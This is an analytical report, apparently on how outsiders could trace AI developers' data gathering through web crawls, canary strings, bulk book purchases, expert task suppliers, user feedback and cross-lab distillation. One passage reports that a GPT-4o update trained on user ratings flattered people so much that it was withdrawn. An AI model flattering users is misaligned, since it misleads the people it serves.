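Cloudflare publishes the broadest data on web crawling available to outsiders. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind its network. They attribute 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare identifies to AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-purpose crawlers, which gather pages for both search and AI, made more than 36% of the requests, and the largest of them is Googlebot.

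That comparison probably exaggerates the increase. Cloudflare has changed its crawler labels twice since July 2026, which also changed its figures for earlier periods. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that, under the new labels, training accounted for about 33% of requests in the second quarter of 2025 and 50% in the second quarter of 2026.

The training share then fell. Elbeyoglu, using data from November 10, puts it at 52.6% in June, 50.7% in July, 44.0% in September and 43.6% in October. Crawling for AI search engines rose from 5.0% to 11.6% between June and October.

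Training crawlers probably made more requests at the end of September than in July, even though their share of AI bot traffic fell, because AI bots made more requests overall. On an index that sets the busiest week of 2026 at 1.00, AI bot traffic was about 0.78 in July and peaked in the week of September 28. Multiplying by the training share gives about 0.40 for July and 0.44 for the peak week. However, the unexplained source in those six countries could account for the difference.

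Other published figures for training are quite different, mainly because they have different denominators. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) counted only AI bots and left out mixed-purpose crawlers such as Googlebot. Fortune (2026) reports a count by the security company HUMAN Security, which has its own customers and way of classifying bots.

| Training share | Share of what | Period | Source |
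|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | Requests from AI-only bots on Cloudflare | July 2025 | Cloudflare |
| 67.5% | AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security sees | 2026 report | Fortune |
| 52% | Requests from crawlers with an identified purpose, including mixed-purpose ones | June 2026 | Weiss and colleagues |
| 43.6% | The same, on the newer labels | October 2026 | Elbeyoglu |

Estimates for individual companies vary even more. The security company DataDome attributes about half of AI bot traffic to Meta (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). On Cloudflare, Meta's main crawler made only 11% of AI-bot requests in October. A watcher's estimate of Meta's activity would therefore depend heavily on which company's data they used.

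These are all shares of bot traffic, and AI bots make up a much smaller share of total web traffic. In 2025 they averaged 4.2% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare, and Googlebot, which Belson counts separately, made another 4.5%.

### How big a crawl has to be

Suppose a developer wants 30 trillion tokens of text, which is near the low end of Patel's range for frontier models. At 4 bytes per token, that is 120 terabytes. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer this in about 27 hours, and many universities and medium-sized companies have one. Somebody who already has the finished text can send it to a secret project over a weekend, or deliver it on a few hard drives and leave no network record.

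Collecting the text from scratch is a much bigger job. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes archives of the web, typically gathers two to three billion pages at a time. These take up roughly 400 terabytes before compression, or about 150 kilobytes a page, most of it code. If a page contains 1,000 tokens of useful text and one page in ten is left after removing duplicates and junk, the developer has to fetch 300 billion pages. That is 45 petabytes, or 375 times the size of the finished collection. Downloading them over the same link would take nearly 14 months, or about three months if websites compress their pages to a little under a quarter of their original size before sending them.

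The share of pages kept may be lower than one in ten. DataComp-LM, a 2024 research project, started with 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl and kept about 4 trillion for its main dataset. A developer with less strict standards would keep more, but the raw crawl would still be far larger than the final dataset.

A crawl of 300 billion requests would not attract Cloudflare's attention by volume alone. Belson reports that Cloudflare handles 81 million requests a second on average, which is about 2.6 quadrillion a year. If the crawl took a year and a fifth of its requests went to sites behind Cloudflare, it would account for roughly one in 40,000 of the requests there. Cloudflare might still detect the crawler by its behavior.

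### Searching a finished model for planted text

A website owner who fails to notice the crawler may still find evidence in a finished model. For example, the owner can plant a marker text, a string that appears nowhere else, and check later whether a model has learned it.

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) turns this into a statistical test. In a simple version, the owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to publish and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the owner measures the probability it assigns to each string. If the model was not trained on the published string, the chance that this string ranks first is one in 1,000. If it ranks first, the owner has good evidence that the developer trained on it.

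It is hard to detect whether a model was trained on a particular string, because models don't memorize most text that appears only once in their training data. Wei and colleagues could reliably detect random-looking strings in BLOOM, a large open model, only if the strings had occurred at least 90 times in its training data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted strings in books and trained a small model on those books. They could not detect medium-length strings that appeared 100 times. They could detect longer strings that appeared 1,000 times, but their best test ranked a planted string above an unplanted one only about three times in four. Software that removes duplicates can also easily catch a string repeated 1,000 times.

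A marker doesn't show how the text reached the developer, either. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, includes a unique string in its files so that developers can filter them out of training data. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *BIG-Bench Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, reported that a version of GPT-4 could reproduce the string. By then others had copied it onto many other pages, any of which could have been the source.

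Researchers have also tried to detect whether a model trained on ordinary text that nobody marked in advance. These membership tests rely on a passage tending to be more predictable to a model that has trained on it. But a passage will also be predictable if it is formulaic or quotes something famous. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) reports that several such tests, tried on models with public training data, did barely better than guessing in most cases. Some earlier successes seem to have come from comparing old passages, which the model had seen, with newer ones it hadn't, so the tests could do well by telling old text from new.

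A model's long, exact recitation of an obscure text is strong evidence that some copy of it was in the training data, but a failure to recite the text is hardly evidence of anything. All of these methods require access to the model, and the better ones also require the probabilities it assigns to each word, which companies often don't provide. They may help establish what a known company did last year, but outsiders can't test a secret project's model if they don't know it exists.

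### Where the trace breaks down

The simplest way to avoid leaving a trace on websites is to use pages that someone else has crawled. Anyone can download Common Crawl's archives, which go back to 2008. The websites' logs show only Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, which made 0.1% of AI-bot requests in July 2025, according to Cloudflare. The company that hosts the archives can see who downloads them, but one more download would hardly stand out. Newer material is getting scarcer, since in October 2026 websites refused about half of CCBot's requests and fulfilled only about a tenth.

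Search companies are in an even better position because they already crawl the whole web and everyone expects them to. The busiest named bot in the 36-website study was YisouSpider, which belongs to a Chinese search engine. If a government asked a domestic search company for its stored pages, no website would see an extra request. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets websites stay in search results while refusing AI training. The arrangement may restrain those three companies, but as long as one crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, a website's log looks the same however the company uses the page.

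AI agents that read pages for their users also make it harder to identify crawling for training data. HUMAN Security, in the report that Fortune cites, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. In September 2026, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* put automated visitors at more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites. For now, timing helps distinguish reading for users from collecting for training. In July 2025, Cloudflare found that fetches for users followed a daily cycle, while training crawls were erratic. But a developer could keep the pages its agents read and train on them later. An automated research department would also read a great deal of the web for its own work, day and night.

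Websites may be making the problem worse by blocking crawlers that identify themselves truthfully. Between July and October 2026, the share of AI-bot requests that websites refused rose from 9.6% to 17.1%, or to 13.3% excluding the six anomalous countries. In September, Cloudflare (2026) began blocking training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, for newly added sites. In October, outside those six countries, websites refused 27% of ClaudeBot's requests but only 4% of Googlebot's. A developer that gets fewer pages because it names its training crawler truthfully can buy a license or stop naming the crawler. If it stops, websites would lose the most useful field in their logs.

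Even a watcher who could identify every crawler would learn little about capability from how much each one fetched. In the 36-website study, Applebot, which Apple uses mainly for search, made almost 100 times as many visits as GPTBot but downloaded slightly less data. On Cloudflare in October 2026, Applebot made 8.3% of AI-bot requests and GPTBot made 5.5%. These figures don't show that Apple was ahead of OpenAI, because some crawlers constantly return to the same pages to keep a search index fresh, while a developer with a good archive may need only the pages that have changed.

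A large new crawler that nobody can identify is worth investigating, particularly if it collects far more text than any obvious product would need. It would at least show that someone wants a copy of the web and doesn't want to be identified. But companies also crawl the web to compare prices, monitor brands and build search indexes, and like AI developers, they have a reason to hide their names because so many websites now block them.

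## Buying data and paying people to make it

Data purchases leave fuller records than web crawls do. A publisher that licenses its archive to an AI company has a signed contract and a payment, while a website may never find out who copied its pages. But far fewer people can see the records of a purchase, and some of those people have agreed to keep them confidential.

### Licensed content

Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements signed between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They call licensing "largely bespoke", meaning the parties negotiate most deals one at a time. Executives and lawyers on both sides know about a deal before anyone signs it. The public learns of it if the publisher announces it, perhaps to attract other buyers.

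Some buyers prefer to stay anonymous. *Your Town's Local History Books* describes an email from Arcadia Publishing, a specialist in picture-heavy local history, telling its authors about an opportunity to provide content to "a major technology company". Hundreds of retired local historians may therefore know that a deal exists but not who the buyer is.

A license shows what the developer received, which may differ from what it wanted most. Andrew Smeall of the academic publisher Sage says in The Scholarly Kitchen's *What Publishing Leaders Say About AI When They're Not on Panels* (2026) that Sage tries to keep its newest and most valuable titles away from AI companies. Smeall is considering a metered service instead, in which AI agents would fetch articles as they needed them. This would leave much more evidence than the sale of an archive, which produces one contract and one large file transfer,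 because the service would record every article an agent opened. If a developer's own research agents used it, the publisher could follow their work almost day by day.

### How Anthropic's book scanning became public

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The case, Bartz v. Anthropic, produced an unusually detailed public record of an AI company buying data in bulk. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, in February 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world". That spring he asked major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. He and his team then emailed large distributors and retailers about buying printed books for a "research library". Anthropic bought millions of books, many of them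 used, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Many outsiders saw part of this buying and scanning. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan* (Price, 2026) reproduces part of a Washington Post investigation, which found that Anthropic often bought books in batches of tens of thousands and that its suppliers included Better World Books and World of Books. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know* quotes a proposal to scanning companies for 500,000 to two million books in six months. Two million books would have required the contractor to process about 11,000 a day.

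Even so, the scanning did not become widely known until June 23, 2025, 16 months after Anthropic hired Turvey, when Judge William Alsup issued the ruling and reporters covered it in articles such as *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models* (Edwards, 2025). The project's name, Project Panama, emerged in January 2026, almost two years after the project began, when a judge unsealed more documents. One of them read, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Alsup also wrote in his ruling that an Anthropic cofounder had downloaded at least five million pirated books in June 2021, four years earlier.

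These disclosures required authors who believed that Anthropic had wronged them, and a court that could make the company hand over documents. A secret government program would probably not face either such authors or a court with that power.

The record is also much more complete on what Anthropic bought than on how it used the books. Only a fraction of the scanned books went into the training data for any one model. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing what went into its training data, then took it back. The purpose was also broad. Futurism reports that one cofounder expected books to teach models "how to write well". Alsup thought Anthropic could have managed without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. A developer that places no bulk orders for books may be paying for one of these substitutes instead.

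### Booksellers trace an anonymous buyer

In 2026 outsiders identified a buyer without a lawsuit. Used-book sellers had begun to notice strange orders around the end of 2025. TechSpot quotes a seller who asked about them on the forum of Alibris, an online marketplace, and an Alibris manager who confirmed "a couple of new bulk buyers". In January 2026 the book wholesaler Ingram wrote to publishers that AI companies were increasingly buying printed books. Ingram offered to stop knowingly selling to them but admitted that it might not know the purpose of a given purchase. Publishers Weekly's *Ingram Offers to Not Sell Books to AI Companies* (2026) reprints the letter.

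The buyers used names such as Red Sparrow Project and Blue Finch Project, according to Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind* (2026). They ordered dozens or hundreds of books at a time, on subjects as varied as home oxygen treatment in Italy and marriage litigation in medieval England, and they didn't haggle. They strongly preferred books with an ISBN, the number that identifies an edition, which would help a buyer keep track of what it had already scanned. These habits suggested AI training but didn't reveal who the buyers were. Marketplaces such as Biblio hide buyers' names from sellers, according to Fast Company Middle East.

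The news site 404 Media traced an order for about 1,000 books with an Apple AirTag, which the bookseller agreed to hide in one of them (404 Media, quoted in Willison, 2026). The site's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reports that the book ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers cut up and scan books. Amazon told the Wall Street Journal that it buys books to improve its products and services.

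An Amazon worker had described the site on Reddit about a year earlier, writing "All we do is scan books." The explanation was public before most sellers had noticed the orders, but reporters did not connect the post to the orders until August 2026.

Other leads did not establish who the books were for. A seller in the Pacific Northwest tracked one book to an Illinois address that matched a large scanning business, which could have been working for any client. Zoom Books, a Canadian company named in several reports, said its purchases were part of its usual trading and recycling. The Atlantic's *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (2026) concludes that nobody knows how many of the orders come from AI companies.

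Sellers can also fail to recognize a data-gathering request when they receive one. Sataua (2026) reports in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* that a company called 2077AI emailed the antiquarian dealer Pieter de Vries a list of 3,001 books and asked about shipping them to China. De Vries thought the email was spam until a journalist called weeks later, and several other Dutch dealers also dismissed it. The list was an unusually direct record of what the buyer wanted, but it didn't point to any particular capability because the books, mostly academic titles from 2020 and 2021, ranged from education to engineering and medicine.

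### From the AI company to a hired expert and back

Commissioned work should be more revealing, because the developer has to explain what it wants. Suppose an AI company finds that its model is bad at drafting leases. It writes a specification covering the kind of task, the difficulty, the quantity and what counts as a good answer, and sends it to a supplier such as Mercor. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts for AI companies (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The supplier searches its network or advertises for property lawyers, tests the applicants and has them sign confidentiality agreements.

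A lawyer then writes a realistic request from a client, a good answer, and a rubric that lists what an answer must contain and how much each item is worth. After another lawyer checks the work, the supplier delivers it in a batch. The AI company has its model attempt the tasks and scores the attempts with the rubrics. It discards tasks that are too easy and orders more of the kind the model still fails. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* gives a similar example from programming, in which an engineer checks code for security flaws and then designs a rubric that the AI company uses to grade its model.

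An RL environment also requires someone to build the software in which the model acts. The lease task might need a mock email account and a filing system that contains the wrong version of the contract. Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026 for this kind of work. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in.

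The job advertisement is the earliest public trace, since it appears before the work starts. It shows the profession and usually the supplier, but it may not name the AI company. The experts see the tasks as soon as they begin, though they may know the customer only by a code name. The supplier knows both the customer and the tasks. Tax authorities learn about the payments last. In the United States, a company generally reports its payments to contractors the following year, on a form that shows who paid whom and how much. If the supplier pays the expert, the form shows neither the AI company nor the task.

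### The size of the market

The main suppliers are private companies, so most revenue figures come from leaked documents, interviews and estimates. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts Surge AI's revenue ahead of Scale AI's in 2024. aitrainer.work, a site for people who do this work, relays more recent estimates of Surge's revenue from private-market trackers. The best evidence is a set of Mercor's financial documents that reached The Information. They showed $614 million in gross revenue for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. The research firm Sacra estimates Mercor's growth rate by the autumn.

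| Supplier | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | 2024 | TBPN Digest |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | TBPN Digest |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion, annualized | Early 2026 | aitrainer.work |
| Mercor | About $360 million, gross | 2025 | Calculated from The Information |
| Mercor | $614 million, gross | First half of 2026 | The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualized gross | End of October 2026 | Sacra |

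An annualized figure is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so it exceeds actual sales when a company is growing quickly. Gross revenue includes money the supplier passes on to its experts. Suppliers also buy from one another, so adding their revenues together would count some money twice. Allowing for these problems, AI companies and others were probably spending several billion dollars a year on this work by late 2026. That total leaves out Turing, another large supplier, and whatever developers spend on their own staff.

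About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. A big order at Mercor during that period was therefore fairly strong evidence of AI development, but weaker evidence of development at the frontier. Mercor's customers include younger companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, and Nvidia uses it for open models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*.

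### What an order gives away

An order from Tencent is the clearest documented case of a developer specifying the data it wants to buy. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, drawing in part on an August 2026 Forbes article, reports that American data suppliers found Chinese AI companies already had requests ready. Tencent wanted training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Forbes's sources estimated that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies.

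The request for data on self-improving AI is the most interesting of these. Tencent went to foreign suppliers for it, even though one would expect an AI company to need little outside help on a subject it can learn about from its own researchers. The suppliers therefore learned about an ambition that the US government would certainly want to know about. The list shows only what Tencent wanted, so we can't tell from it whether the company's models improved. And because Tencent is a known AI developer, the list helps show what a company is working on rather than whether a hidden program exists.

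Data orders can also give early signs of new products. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers building financial models to train its AI. In December OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and advertised its improved score on spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers. The Bloomberg report gave attentive readers about two months' warning of that improvement. But OpenAI had been open about wanting its models to do office work, so the warning was mostly about timing and detail.

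AI companies seem to think that their data orders are revealing. In 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, and OpenAI stopped using Scale for data annotation. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave as well, because rival labs worried about strategic and technical leaks. Governments could also gain information through annotation companies. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) warns that foreign investment in American annotation companies might give competitors access to valuable data.

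Some of this information leaks by accident. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had kept confidential project material for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. In spring 2026 Mercor suffered a large data breach, and Dina reports that it lost Meta's business as a result. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* relayed unconfirmed reports suggesting that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that such datasets help labs reach high performance in new fields. A thief might therefore learn what a developer is trying to achieve and how.

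An order is stronger evidence the more unusual it is. AI companies already recruit former bankers, consultants and lawyers through Mercor, Foody said on a conference panel (Zeff, 2025, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*). Foody now wants to build evaluations for more than 800 occupations. If every large developer buys tasks in nearly every profession, one more order for lawyers is very weak evidence. A sudden order for 200 virologists from an unknown customer would be stronger evidence. Job advertisements are an easy place to look for such changes, though a supplier may also advertise to fill its network before it has an order.

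### Why a buyer may stay hidden

Confidentiality agreements prevent many of the people who sell or make data from talking about it. Rare Book Monthly's *Who Is Suddenly Buying Large Numbers of Old Books?* (2026) attributes the silence of most European bookshops selling in bulk to non-disclosure terms. Experts who write training tasks usually sign similar terms.

Intermediaries make it harder to identify the buyer, even when people are willing to talk. Before Mercor dealt directly with AI companies, Scale asked it for a thousand programmers, according to *Feeding the machine*. Both companies were then between those programmers and the final customer. A secret project could add a front company that posed as, say, a legal software business.

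That disguise is becoming more plausible because real legal software businesses now buy the same thing. Foody writes that Fortune 500 companies and makers of AI applications are adopting the services Mercor built for frontier labs. They can train an open model further for their own work. Customers other than foundation-model makers already accounted for 9% of Mercor's revenue, or about $55 million in six months.

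A state program could avoid the market by assigning government doctors, engineers and officers to write the tasks. It would need no advertisement or supplier, and the salaries would already be in the budget. All of Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about six million hours of expert work at an average of $100 an hour, or roughly 6,000 people working full time for half a year. A large government could find that many experts, but they would all know something about the program, which is perhaps the main weakness of this approach.

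Developers can also replace human judgment with AI. As early as 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI method used a model instead of human raters to compare answers for harmfulness. Rubrics reduce the need for human judgment much further, since an expert can write one in an afternoon and a model can use it to grade a million attempts. As a result, developers probably now use far fewer human judgments per training example.

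Spending on people has nevertheless kept rising. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized gross revenue roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, although some of that growth may be business taken from rivals. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* finds that human data work has changed with each stage of AI training but has never disappeared. Experts now spend less time choosing the better of two answers and more time designing tasks that models still fail. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* is more cautious about how essential the suppliers are, because their customers have sometimes cut spending. The suppliers are also automating. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. None of these figures measures what share of training feedback still comes from people.

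A fall in orders for expert tasks is hard to interpret. A developer that stops buying them may have run out of money or moved the work in-house. It may also have a model that can write and grade the tasks well enough on its own, so the most advanced developer could be buying the least.

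## Learning from users, other companies' models and the physical world

A developer that stops buying expert tasks may be getting similar data from its own customers, since each use of a model creates a new record. Questioning a rival's model or having a robot try to fold a shirt also creates new data. The developer can get this data only by interacting with users, other models or the physical world, because no existing archive contains it.

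### Conversations and corrections

Suppose an accountant asks a model to repair a spreadsheet. The first attempt produces an error, the accountant pastes the error message into the chat, and the second attempt works. The developer now has a real request, a failed answer, the error message and a successful answer. The developer can train the model to imitate the second answer or to prefer it to the first, and can also build an RL environment around the spreadsheet and train later models in it.

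In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described a fast version of this loop for its model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Training rewards the model when the programmer accepts a suggestion and penalizes it slightly when the programmer ignores one. Cursor received more than 400 million requests a day and needed about two hours to release a version and collect the reactions for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

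Users sometimes reward things the developer doesn't want. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The large American developers treat consumer and business data differently. Under their policies at the end of 2025, OpenAI trained on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and Google did much the same with its Gemini app. Anthropic asked its consumer users to choose, and kept the conversations of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days. None of the three trained on business customers' data by default. A developer that keeps its promises therefore cannot train on much of the most valuable professional work unless the customer agrees to share it.

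Some developers seem not to follow their own terms of service. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses Xiaomi, Moonshot and DeepSeek of feeding their users' conversations into Claude and training on its responses. Anthropic thinks this probably broke those terms. Xiaomi had offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended it. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi did so partly to attract developers whose sessions it could reuse. Outsiders could see the free trial but could only guess at its purpose.

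A developer that relies on customers for data has to offer them a product, which it can hardly keep secret. The alternative is to rely on its own staff and AI agents. In mid-2025 ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. If 5,000 employees each sent 100 a day, they would produce one message for every 5,000 from the public. Agents can easily make up the difference in volume, since they can work through millions of tasks, but they can't provide the same variety. OpenAI and academic economists found that only about 4% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. An AI company's staff could cover programming very well, but would send few messages about nursing or tax disputes.

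Internal use can probably replace customers for programming and AI research, but it replaces them poorly for most other work. A state program could do better by giving the model to several hundred thousand civil servants or soldiers, who do a wide range of jobs, but it would have to trust all of them to keep it secret.

### Training on a rival's answers

To distill a rival's model, a developer saves the model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the developer's model can learn the method as well as the result. The developer can also use the rival's model to write practice tasks or grade its own model's attempts.

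Distillation has many legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

Three American companies described such querying within two weeks of one another in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the language of the question. Google attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world but named none. Mahmood's testimony to a House committee nevertheless lists Google among the companies that have accused Chinese rivals.

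OpenAI did name a rival, DeepSeek, in its memo to the same committee. The News quotes the memo, which describes accounts associated with DeepSeek employees and code they had written to collect outputs automatically. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI first made the accusation about a year before the memo, shortly after DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot in September 2026.

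Anthropic has published the most detail. In February it said three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Its September report covers seven companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

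| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | None |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
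| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba totals overlap in time, so they can't be added. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of data gathering. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, so part of their traffic served customers as well as providing training data. Most of Zhipu's exchanges in one ten-day period were used to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

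Even the largest total is small compared with a pre-training dataset. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens, or 1% of a 30-trillion-token dataset. The data is valuable because a strong model wrote it, and it is mainly suited to post-training.

### How the companies identified their rivals

Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations on the same request, arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow ability. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but this pattern probably means that somebody is collecting training data. To identify who was responsible, Anthropic compared network addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior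 Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behavior on their own systems.

The MiniMax case comes closest to an early warning. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

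The requests also showed what the rivals were working on. Alibaba's requests focused on software engineering, long tasks and kernels, which are low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help develop RL environments and research new model designs. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu built hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and had an American model solve them. A foreign government would learn much more from the content of such requests than from a count of web pages fetched.

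### What the accused companies and critics replied

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that Washington applies a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The companies have said less. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters in February. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also later named.

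In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations instead.

The US government published a longer case in September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies name six companies, list the American models that each one queried, and claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They say that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, or they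 may have got the dates wrong.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm this. The only distillation case it describes involving Fable or Mythos models is Zhipu's attempt on Fable. Anthropic chose which cases to include, so it may have left Moonshot's out.

The evidence that Chinese developers queried American models on a very large scale is fairly strong. Several companies reported it separately, and their accounts are quite specific about who did what. How much this improved the Chinese developers' models is much less certain. Outsiders cannot check the logs, and the companies that hold them compete with the accused developers. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

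### A trace that only one company can see

Only the queried company sees the whole pattern of requests to its models. Cloud providers and resellers may see parts of it, but website operators, satellite analysts and the public see none of it until that company discloses it. If a developer spreads its questions over several American companies' models, each company sees only a fraction of them, which is why the three agencies urge AI companies to pool what they know.

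The trace is quite specific once an analyst has identified the customer, but identifying the customer is difficult. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a gray market that sells access to American models in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists use it, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. A large group of suspicious accounts may therefore include many people who just want help with their code. Resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts in this way. A company that buys transcripts doesn't have to query the model itself, so the model's developer sees only the ordinary users who asked the questions.

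A secret project could also avoid the trace entirely by distilling an open-weight model, which it could download and run on its own machines. The best open models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, so the project would give up some quality.

Watching for distillation is a good way to follow the companies in second place, but a poor way to find a secret leader. A developer distills a rival's model because that model is better at something, so heavy querying suggests that the developer is behind, at least in that area. A project well ahead of everyone else would have little to copy.

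Distillation may also be leaving less visible evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defenses had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. If that is right, a fall in suspicious requests mostly reflects better defenses. But a company can count only the requests it recognizes, so the count would also fall if rivals' requests became harder to recognize.

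### Robots, cameras and vehicles

Physical skills need data that hardly anyone has written down, such as how hard to grip an egg. Developers can collect it by having people steer robots by remote control while the robots record camera images and the position of every joint. A model then learns to predict the next movement.

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, runs a training center of this kind in Shanghai. It has about 4,000 square meters of mock homes, shops and workplaces and around 100 robots. By March 2025 AgiBot had published a dataset of more than a million recorded attempts at 217 tasks. Reuters visited that spring and found the site operating 17 hours a day. A center like this is hard to hide because it needs a large building, a hundred similar robots and enough operators for two shifts, and it has to advertise for those operators. In practice nobody tries to, because Chinese cities subsidize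 and publicize such centers.

Recording video from workers' own point of view requires much less equipment. In November 2025 the startup Build AI released 10,000 hours of such video, which more than 2,000 factory workers had recorded with head-mounted cameras. The collection is about 16 terabytes and fits on a single large hard drive. The same month, the Los Angeles Times described workers in southern India who folded hand towels hundreds of times a day with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The factory owners and workers know about this recording, but it would not show up in satellite images or permit records.

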